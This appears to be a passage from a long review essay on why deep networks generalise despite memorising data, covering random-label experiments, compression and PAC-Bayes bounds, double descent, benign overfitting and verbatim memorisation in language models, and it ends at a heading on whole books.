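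Even a simple network can memorise random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n examples with d input numbers each. The construction turns each example into a single number, sorts the examples by that number, and assigns each one a hidden unit with a threshold just below its number. The first example activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so setting the output weights in order can give each example its required value. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, less than one eleventh of the number in the smallest network in the table.

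None of this contradicts the classical bounds, which only set an upper limit on the error. Other theorems set a lower limit, but Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that these concern worst-case sources of data, and photographs need not be among them. They also proved that linear models with more parameters than examples can fit any training labels and can still, with suitable parameters, predict the test data perfectly. So the puzzle also applies to linear models, and solving it means explaining which of the many possible fits training arrives at.

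### Patterns first, noise later

Some real images are consistently easier for a network to learn than others, which should not happen if the network memorises them the way it memorises noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, with one pass through the data each time. With real data, the networks got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than they would by chance. This suggests that real examples are easy when they fit patterns that many other examples share.

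The researchers then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and measured accuracy on new, correctly labelled images throughout training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The share of images with an adversarial example very close by also rose sharply in this later phase. Arpit and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the boundaries between classes had become more complex, as they would if the network had to make exceptions for individual images.

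They also found that regularisation does more than the earlier experiments suggested. Dropout in particular could limit accuracy on random labels with almost no effect on accuracy on real data. Greater flexibility sometimes helped, though. When they mixed noise images into MNIST, the networks that did best on real digits were larger than those needed for clean data, perhaps because a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the digits.

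Theory explains this order of learning for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network with several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarises the finding that gradient descent in these networks learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fits noise late in training. Ordinary networks are not linear, and Arpit and colleagues wrote that it was still "unclear" why they find solutions that generalise.

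### What a network learns from random labels

A network can learn useful features while memorising random labels. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation, which Zhang and colleagues had left out. The augmentation cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at every step, and blended pairs of images together with their labels. Each image kept the same random label however it was cropped, flipped or recoloured.

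To find out what the network had learned, the researchers removed its last layers and classified each new image by the true classes of the 20 training images whose features in the remaining layers were most similar. On CIFAR-10 this gave 76.2% accuracy, compared with 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation and 40.6% for an untrained network. The last layers had memorised the random labels perfectly, and when the researchers tested those layers in the same way, accuracy on the true classes collapsed.

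Their explanation is that augmentation creates more distinct images than the network can memorise one by one, so it can fit them all only by treating the different versions of a photograph as the same thing. To do this it learns features that ignore cropping and colour, which happen to be useful for recognising objects. A control experiment supports this. They replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs with 50 different photographs from the same true class, all with the same random label. This would be ideal augmentation for ordinary training, but accuracy was only 12.41%, because the network can memorise 50,000 separate photographs.

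People chose these alterations because they do not change what a picture shows. The augmentation therefore carried information that the labels lacked, and the network could use it to learn about cats.

Networks also retain useful features without augmentation if some of the labels are correct. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly random labels and then built a simple classifier from the activity of each layer. In all but one case, at least one layer's classifier was significantly more accurate on new images than the network itself, even though it was built with the same corrupted labels. Some of the accuracy lost to noisy labels is therefore lost in how later layers use the features, rather than in the features themselves.

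Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, and their disagreement grew along with their confidence. Networks trained on real labels largely agreed on new images. Memorising the random labels therefore did not lead the networks to a shared rule for new images, such as giving each one the label of the most similar training image, and their answers depended heavily on their starting points.

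Attri and Guth may slightly overstate their case when they suggest that networks memorising arbitrary labels use no inductive bias, meaning no built-in preference among solutions. With real photographs, the 20 networks disagreed less than they would have if each had picked its answers independently. Disagreement came close to that level only with random pixels.

The networks also did not store each example separately. As the training set grew, a network needed fewer passes through the data to learn 95% of the random labels. The formula that Attri and Guth fitted to their measurements gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and about 36 for 50,000. Arpit and colleagues, by contrast, had found that networks trained on noise needed more passes as the training set grew. The two studies used different networks and data, Attri and Guth ran each setting only once, and nobody has yet identified the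 mechanism.

### A preference in place of a limit

Wilson thinks that none of this required rethinking generalisation, and attributes the apparent puzzle to the assumption that a model can avoid overfitting only if its designer limits what it can represent. The alternative is a soft inductive bias, which lets the model represent almost anything but favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

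Wilson's main example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + ⋯, with powers of x as high as 150. The loss adds a penalty to the error on the data:

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The penalty on each coefficient wⱼ grows with the power j. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty for the first power, 1,024 for the tenth, and over a million for the twentieth. When the data lie on a straight line, countless polynomials pass through every point, but the straight line has by far the smallest penalty. When the data are noise, no polynomial with a small penalty fits, but if the loss gives enough weight to the error, the fitted polynomial uses its high powers to pass through the points. A polynomial with this penalty can therefore memorise noise and still find simple rules, as deep networks do. In a test on three problems with training sets of different sizes,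 a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and a 15th-order polynomial without it.

A more direct comparison uses a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that starts with a probability for every possible function and updates these probabilities to match the data. Wilson fitted one to versions of CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels. It made no training errors, and its accuracy on new images declined gradually as that share grew, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues had found in networks.

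The theory for such models is a small change to the finite-hypothesis bound. The proof of that bound allows a total probability of failure δ and divides it equally among the |H| hypotheses. The shares do not have to be equal. Choose a weight P(h) for every hypothesis before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and give hypothesis h the share P(h)δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

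true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

for every h at once. The term ln|H| has become ln(1/P(h)). What matters now is how much weight the chosen model had in advance, and not how many other models there were. The set H can even be infinite, as long as one can list its members, so theorists call this a countable-hypothesis bound.

A natural choice is to give more weight to models with shorter descriptions, for example by halving the weight for every extra bit. A model that compresses to 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, then has ln(1/P(h)) = 16,000 × 0.693, or about 11,090. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the added term is the square root of 11,093/100,000, which is about 0.33. If the model makes no training errors, its true error is at most 33%. Counting every possible setting of a million-parameter network gave an added term of 14.9.

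If a network has memorised random labels, anyone who has the images and the compressed model can recover the labels by running the model, so the compressed model cannot be much smaller than the list of labels. Each label, chosen at random from ten classes, takes 3.32 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The same calculation then gives an added term of at least 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing. This bound can therefore distinguish learning from memorising, which a bound based only on capacity cannot do. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple, and Wilson proposes their compressed size as that measure.

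PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution Q over models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P. If a network works equally well when its parameters shift a little, Q can spread over those settings and takes fewer bits to describe. Wilson cites one such bound, by Lotfi and colleagues, which guarantees with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

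### Why does training find compressible solutions?

To evaluate such a bound, a researcher trains a network, compresses it, and puts its compressed size and training error into the formula. The bound shows that if the model fits the data and compresses well, it will generalise, but it does not explain why training produced a compressible model. Some networks fit the training images and fail on new ones. A researcher can make one by training it on both sets of images, with wrong labels for the new ones.

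*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) objects that PAC-Bayes bounds rely on training finding flat solutions but do not explain why it finds them. (A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss.) *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the bounds that are not vacuous.

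Wilson suggests that, among all the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise may take up far more of the parameter space than those that do not, so almost any search would end at one of them. The best evidence is an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues, instead of using gradient descent, drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This method is practical only for small problems, because the chance that a random setting fits the data falls quickly as examples are added. It is also unclear why the settings that generalise would take up so much of the space. Wilson says that larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions and calls the reason a "fascinating open question".

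Chatterjee and Zielinski propose an explanation based on gradient descent. Each step follows the average of the gradients for the individual examples. Where these gradients point in the same direction, they add up, and where they point in different directions, the average is weak. Their simplest illustration is a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one private feature and one that all four share, and either would be enough to predict its label. In the average gradient, the shared feature's component is four times as large as each private feature's, so its weight grows four times as fast. If the weights start at zero, training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four private ones. For a fifth example, which has the shared feature and a new private one, the model predicts 80% of the correct value. Without the shared feature,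 the same procedure puts a weight of 1 on each of the four private features, which fits the training examples perfectly but predicts zero for the fifth.

This reproduces the puzzle in a model small enough to solve by hand and suggests why networks learn shared patterns first. The evidence from real networks is less clear. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that in AlexNet, the gradients of different examples agreed strongly for random labels as well as real ones. They attribute this to layers that do not do the memorising. If they are right, a single figure for the whole network is a poor guide. If random guessing also finds solutions that generalise, gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation, although it may still favour such solutions.

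Another way to test an explanation is to change something that should not matter. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 network on small pictures of clothing and computed the path norm, a measure based on the sizes of the trained weights that theorists have used to predict generalisation. When they switched to another common variant of gradient descent, the path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on small training sets, while the test error barely changed. The path norm is therefore unlikely to cause good performance.

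One of the most trusted PAC-Bayes measures was steadier, but it took nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' error rates on these datasets differ widely. A bound based on the probability that random parameters would fit the training labels ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the training sets grew. This supports Wilson's idea that good solutions take up most of the space. But the calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process and ignores the training process, so it cannot show what difference learned features make.

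Wilson is therefore right that a model can fit noise and still generalise without contradicting learning theory, and that models other than deep networks do this too. The bounds show which property of a trained network is enough for it to generalise. Researchers can only partly explain why training so reliably gives networks that property, and Wilson agrees that they are in the "early stages" of understanding how scale and other factors produce it.

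### What is still distinctive about deep networks

Wilson lists three properties that are relatively distinctive of deep networks, though not unique to them. One is mode connectivity. If researchers train the same network twice from different starting points, they get two different settings of the parameters. Researchers have found simple curved paths between such settings along which the training loss stays close to zero, whereas people used to think that regions of high loss separated them. Networks at different points on such a path make different predictions on new data, so they are different solutions rather than one solution written in different ways.

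A single network design can also be useful for many kinds of problem. Engineers once built separate kinds of model for images, text and tables, but now use transformers, the design behind current language models, for nearly all of them. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of measurements about as well as models built for that purpose, without further training. Wilson suggests that both networks and real-world data tend towards patterns with short descriptions, which would explain why one design suits so many problems.

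Wilson considers representation learning the most important property. Many older methods compute a weighted sum of features that someone fixed in advance, and training adjusts only the weights. A deep network also learns the features, and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them similarly. It can then estimate angles that were missing from its training data.

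The choice of features can matter more than the method that uses them. Zhang and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 labels exactly with a classical method that compares images pixel by pixel, and it misclassified 46% of new images. When they first passed the images through a layer of random image filters, the error fell to 17%, close to that of their Inception network without regularisation. Those filters were not learned, so much of the benefit on this task came from a design suited to images. Networks can also fit their features to the task. They do this efficiently even for inputs with thousands of dimensions, though Wilson writes that it is "not entirely clear why".

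## Why can a network with more parameters than data points beat a smaller one?

According to the bias-variance trade-off, enlarging a model beyond a certain size only raises its error on new data. Belkin and colleagues studied models far beyond that size and found a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises to a peak at the size where the model can only just fit its training data exactly. With more parameters than that, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

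The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit all its training data. Beyond it, many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, so the test error depends on which one training finds. In the cases theorists can solve, training finds the setting with the smallest weights, and a larger model can usually fit the data with smaller weights.

### Measuring the second descent

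Belkin and colleagues got their cleanest curves from a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never change. Training sets only the output weights, so a computer can solve for the best values exactly. When many settings fitted the data, the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the smallest-norm solution. They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. As they added hidden units, the test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook U, to a peak at 10,000 units, where the network fitted every training example but could not classify new digits at all. With more units the error fell again, eventually below that of the best small network.

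Training all the weights of a small network on 4,000 images of digits also produced a peak in test error. The peak came near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because the network had to match ten output values for each image. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve. Wilson later reproduced double descent in a simple linear model.

Parts of this were not new. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why most researchers missed double descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs. Those who used more flexible models also used regularisation, which flattens the peak. In neural networks the peak is narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few network sizes can easily miss it.

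In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same shape in modern networks. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then trained ResNet18s of different widths for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked at the widths that could barely fit the training set and fell again for wider networks, up to the standard ResNet18 width. Wrong labels make the peak higher, but it also appeared in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, the error only levelled off near the width where the networks could just fit the training set.

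### When more data or longer training hurts

The number of parameters does not determine the position of the peak by itself. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. Longer training raises the EMC, and noisier labels lower it. They hypothesize that a change that raises the EMC will lower the test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise the error when the two are close.

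A large network can thus pass through the peak during a single training run. When a large ResNet18 was trained with noisy labels, its test error fell, rose around the time the network fit its training set, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the error could end below its first minimum. The error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training did not fall again, so stopping early was better.

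Extra data moves the threshold towards larger models, so a network that was past the peak can end up on it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in transformers that translate German into English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 examples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. Over a range of sizes, small image networks trained on CIFAR-10 did no better with four times as much data.

The hypothesis would be hard to refute with a result near the threshold, because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε and could not say in advance how wide the critical region is. They also report that the effects often disappear if training stops at the point of lowest test error, since the network then never fits its training data completely. They found one exception, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

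### Least squares with too many weights

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that each output is a weighted sum of p inputs plus random noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ⋯ + βₚxₚ + noise

The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has variance σ², and r², the sum of the squared true weights, measures the strength of the signal. A model fits p weights to n examples by least squares and takes the smallest-norm solution if there are several. The ratio γ = p/n is the number of parameters per data point. The excess error is the average squared difference, on new examples, between the model's prediction and the one that the true weights would give. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that when n and p are both large, the excess error approaches

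σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

The terms with σ² are variance, and the term with r² is squared bias. The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The last column gives the sum of the squared fitted weights, which would be 5 for the true weights.

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Sum of squared fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
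| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5, and least squares does worse than that near the threshold.

This happens because at the threshold exactly one setting of the weights fits the data, and that setting also fits the noise. Suppose a model has two weights, both truly 1, and two training examples with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct outputs are 2 and 2.1. If noise changes 2.1 to 2.2, the only weights that fit are 0 and 2. Because the inputs are so similar, it takes a large change in the weights to fit a small change in the output. For a new input (1, −1), the model then predicts −2 instead of the correct 0.

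If we add a third input that has no effect on the output, and it is 1 in one training example and −1 in the other, infinitely many settings of the three weights fit the data. The smallest is about (1.00, 1.05, −0.05). It reproduces the noisy outputs exactly, yet its prediction for the new input is between −0.1 and 0, whether the third input is 1 or −1. Because the third input differs between the two training examples, the model can use it to fit the noise with a small adjustment to the weights.

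The table shows the same effect on a larger scale. Beyond the threshold, the model spreads the fit over more weights, so each can be smaller and the variance falls, but the fitted signal shrinks too. At γ = 10, the squared fitted weights add up to 0.61 instead of 5, and the model does little better than predicting zero.

In this simplest case the second valley is never lower than the first. With these numbers it lies near γ = 1.8, where the excess error is 3.47, compared with 1 at γ = 0.5. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, there is no second valley, only a slow decline towards the error of predicting zero. Small models have an advantage here because the formula assumes that they already include every input that matters. Keeping 100 inputs and varying the amount of data may be more natural. By the formula, 50 examples then give an excess error of 3.5, 91 examples about 10.5, and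 200 examples 1. Nearly doubling the data can therefore triple the error, just as more data made some of the translation models worse.

A larger model can beat the best smaller one only if its extra parameters add something useful. Hastie and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If a model sees only some of the inputs that matter, adding inputs can reduce its bias, and the lowest error can then lie above the threshold. If the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, each new input adds a little information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling however large γ becomes. They consider this second case the closest to what people observe in neural networks. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) similarly finds that in networks with a fixed random first layer, overparameterised models reach the lowest error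 as long as the noise is not too strong.

Engineers can also avoid the peak with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights. In the model with independent inputs, a well-chosen penalty beats the smallest-norm solution at every γ. But with a few hidden quantities and a very large model, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so fitting the data exactly works best.

### Why gradient descent finds the smallest solution

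In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the smallest-norm solution without any penalty on the weights. Each step is

β(k+1) = β(k) + t Xᵀ(y − Xβ(k))

where the rows of X are the training inputs, y lists the outputs, and t is the step size. The bracket contains the current error on each example, so a step adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its error. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs.

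Suppose some other setting also fits the data. The difference between the two solutions changes no training prediction, so it is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to the solution that gradient descent found. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖other solution‖² = ‖gradient descent's solution‖² + ‖difference‖²

and the other solution must be longer. The proof requires steps small enough for the process to settle. It also depends on the starting point, because no step can remove a component that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

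For example, in Chatterjee and Zielinski's small model with shared and private features, gradient descent found weights whose squares add up to 0.8. Fitting the same data with only the shared feature gives a sum of 1, and fitting it with only the private features gives a sum of 4.

Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models if training hardly changes their weights. Theorists call this lazy training. In this case, gradient descent finds roughly the smallest change to the starting weights that fits the data. But a network has to change its weights more to learn new features, and Hastie and colleagues call the question of which solutions gradient descent tends to find in fully nonlinear models "a broadly open problem".

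### When fitting noise does no harm

Benign overfitting is a stronger property than double descent, which describes the shape of a curve. A model overfits benignly when it fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) formally defines overfitting in regression as benign if, as the number of examples grows without limit, the chance that an exact fit exists tends to one and the excess error tends to zero. The model in the table does not meet this definition at any fixed γ above 1, because some excess error always remains.

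Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm solution does have this property. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions, where a direction is a particular combination of inputs. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest. If we set aside the k strongest, the effective number of the rest is

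R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², summed over i > k

If the remaining directions are all equally weak, R is simply how many there are. For a suitable k, the noise adds about

σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the excess error, up to constant factors. The k/n part is the usual cost of estimating k weights from n examples, and n/R is the cost of storing the noise in the weak directions. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01, so fitting all the noise costs only about 2% of its variance. With 10,000 weak directions the figure is 11%.

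With so many weak directions, each training example has a nearly unique pattern along them. The model can correct its answer for one example by adding a little of that pattern to its weights, which hardly affects its answer for a new example with a different pattern. Benign overfitting in this setting therefore requires overparameterisation, with far more weak directions than training examples. The total variance in the weak directions must also be small enough that the model can still learn the signal.

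The theorem also assumes that the average output is a weighted sum of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the smallest-norm solution is generally not the best one, even if the variances are ideal.

Belkin and colleagues describe the preference for small norms as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this presents a substantive assumption as a familiar principle. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem does the same for the norm of an individual model. Belkin and colleagues prove something close to this for data without noise, with an upper limit on the error that grows with the norm of the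 fitted function plus the norm of the true one. That helps only if the true function has a small norm, so the objection largely holds. Preferring small weights tends to work when the signal lies along a few strong directions, but it removes most of a signal that is spread evenly over far more directions than there are examples.

### How much carries over to deep networks

The peak is the best-understood part of double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several networks helps considerably near the threshold, as expected if most of the error there is variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* also attributes double descent largely to variance, and warns that the effect does not mean larger models always generalise better.

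A larger network's advantage may seem surprising partly because we judge a model's complexity by counting its parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts new data. The double descent curves of linear regression, decision trees and boosting become ordinary U shapes when plotted against this measure, and the paper finds the same effect in deep learning. A huge model past the peak in error can effectively use fewer parameters than a smaller model at the peak.

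Practitioners may rarely encounter the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation should remove it and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They think researchers should use double descent to test broad theories of deep learning rather than treat it as a separate puzzle. That seems reasonable for the peak, but it does not explain why large networks can fit noise and still do well.

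The theorems cover only a small part of that question. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with many more dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 has far more examples than dimensions, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

Experiments show that fitting the training data exactly is not enough to make a network predict well. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three plain networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. In the largest, the test loss rose while the network learned the wrong labels, then began a second descent after about 7,000 passes through the data. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as well, but their test loss did not descend again. In the later layers of the largest network,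 activity for correctly labelled images grew apart from activity for wrongly labelled ones, which might keep the wrong labels from affecting other predictions. Yet the middle-sized network separated them to a similar degree, so separation cannot be the whole explanation. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) attributes double descent during training to a model learning different features at different speeds. Kubo and colleagues reply that such accounts do not explain how a network that has fitted all the noise can still predict well, and they see no consensus on the mechanism.

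In image generators, a second descent can occur without benign overfitting. A diffusion model produces pictures by removing noise step by step, and it learns to do so through regression, by predicting the noise added to training images. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, using m noisy versions of each of n images. They also solved a simplified model exactly. In that model, the error starts to rise at a size proportional to n but doesn't peak until a size proportional to n × m. Past the peak, the error falls again but settles above its first minimum.

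The variance falls there as it does in ordinary regression, but the bias keeps growing. Training still favours solutions that remove fresh noise well, but only from the training images, and the best way to do that is to reproduce those images. With early stopping, however, large networks performed best, and they also beat fully trained networks of every size.

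## How much of their training data do generative models store, and why?

A generative model produces text, images or sound instead of a label, so its output can contain what it has memorised. In verbatim memorisation, a model stores a training passage or image precisely enough to reproduce it nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. This requires storing more detail than fitting random labels, where a network only has to store which label belongs to which picture.

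Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues exactly as the passage did. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model produces s when prompted with p, picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if a training sentence gives someone's phone number, and the model completes the first half of the sentence with the right digits, the number is extractable.

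Language models can memorise training passages with almost no overfitting, although people expected the two to go together. Overfitting shows as a lower loss on training data than on new data, but a large language model may go through most of its text only once or a few times, and afterwards the two losses are nearly equal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) tried to tell training passages from new ones by their loss. The formula they derived from their experiments predicts that this works no better than guessing on an average passage for current models, which have a hundred or more training tokens per parameter. These models can still recite particular passages, because a few memorised passages barely change an average over trillions of tokens.

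### Size, repetition and prompt length

The early evidence came in 2020, when Carlini and other researchers queried GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and identified 600 memorised examples by hand. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so this was a very loose lower limit on how much it had memorised.

The 2022 study could be more systematic because it used models with public training data. The GPT-Neo models came in four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and were all trained on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text. The researchers gave them passages with the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) missing and counted a passage as memorised only if the model supplied all 50 exactly. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. For the comparisons that follow, they deliberately over-sampled long and often-repeated passages, so the percentages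 show how memorisation changes, not how much of the Pile a model stored.

Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict text better in general, so the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

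The share of strings that the models reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the Pile. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450, so a failed attempt to extract a passage is weak evidence that a model has not stored it.

When memorisation happens during training is less settled. Image networks trained on partly random labels learned the general patterns first and the noise later. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that in the Pythia models, another family with public training data, a lot of verbatim memorisation happens early. The two results may not conflict, since a passage repeated hundreds of times is one of the stronger patterns in the data.

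### Memorised, or merely predictable?

Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce a string without having memorised it. For example, a model that can add will output the answer to a sum it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept that a single reproduction proves little, but argue that memorisation can be established by comparing the model's success on training text with its success on text that was not in its training data. The model cannot have memorised the latter, so its success there shows how much predictability alone can achieve.

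Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on completing passages from Wikipedia. When the model had to supply only the last ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of comparable passages from outside the training data. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore not memorisation, and studies that rely on short endings can overstate how much models memorise considerably.

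The comparison also gives a formal test. Take N control passages that the model has not seen, and score every passage by the probability that the model gives to its ending. For a passage s, compute

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls, a passage that outscores all of them has p = 0.001. If researchers claim memorisation only when p is at most 0.001, the chance of wrongly flagging an unseen passage is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee depends on the controls matching the tested passages in every respect except whether they were in the training set, which is hard to ensure in practice.

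A model can therefore memorise a passage that nobody will ever extract from it. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with public weights, the probability above which a 50-token ending counted as memorised lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An ending with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would thus count as memorised, although no feasible number of attempts would produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it passes the memorisation test and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. Exact matching, on the other hand, can miss memorised text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model that replaces a comma with a semicolon has still memorised the sentence.

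### How much can a parameter hold?

Extraction finds particular passages but cannot give a total. Morris and colleagues approached the total through compression. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a standard method can store the text in −log₂ p(x) bits with the model's help. Let p_ref(x) be the probability from a reference model that captures only the general patterns in such data. When the trained model does better than the reference, the number of bits it has memorised about x is

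log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x)

The clearest case is random text, which has no general patterns to learn. The researchers used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model gives one of these strings a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, specifying the string takes only 104 more bits, so the model must store the other 600.

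They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large collections of such strings. The total amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. In further experiments, double descent appeared when the data began to exceed this capacity. One theory they mention is that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so begins to generalise.

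At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put its training text at 15 trillion tokens and about 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, so the terabyte figure presumably refers to compressed text, which is the right thing to compare with a capacity in bits. The model could then hold about 0.05% of its training text, and only if it stored nothing else.

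This estimate is a large extrapolation, because the model is 400 times as large as the largest one in the random-text experiments. Other set-ups give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times during training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits for small transformers that memorise random labels. By any of these figures, the model could store far less than 1% of the text.

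Morris and colleagues trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed all duplicates. Extraction became less successful as the training set grew, until the models completed training passages no more often than new ones. The conclusion that large models store hardly any text holds only for an average passage without copies.

### Whole books

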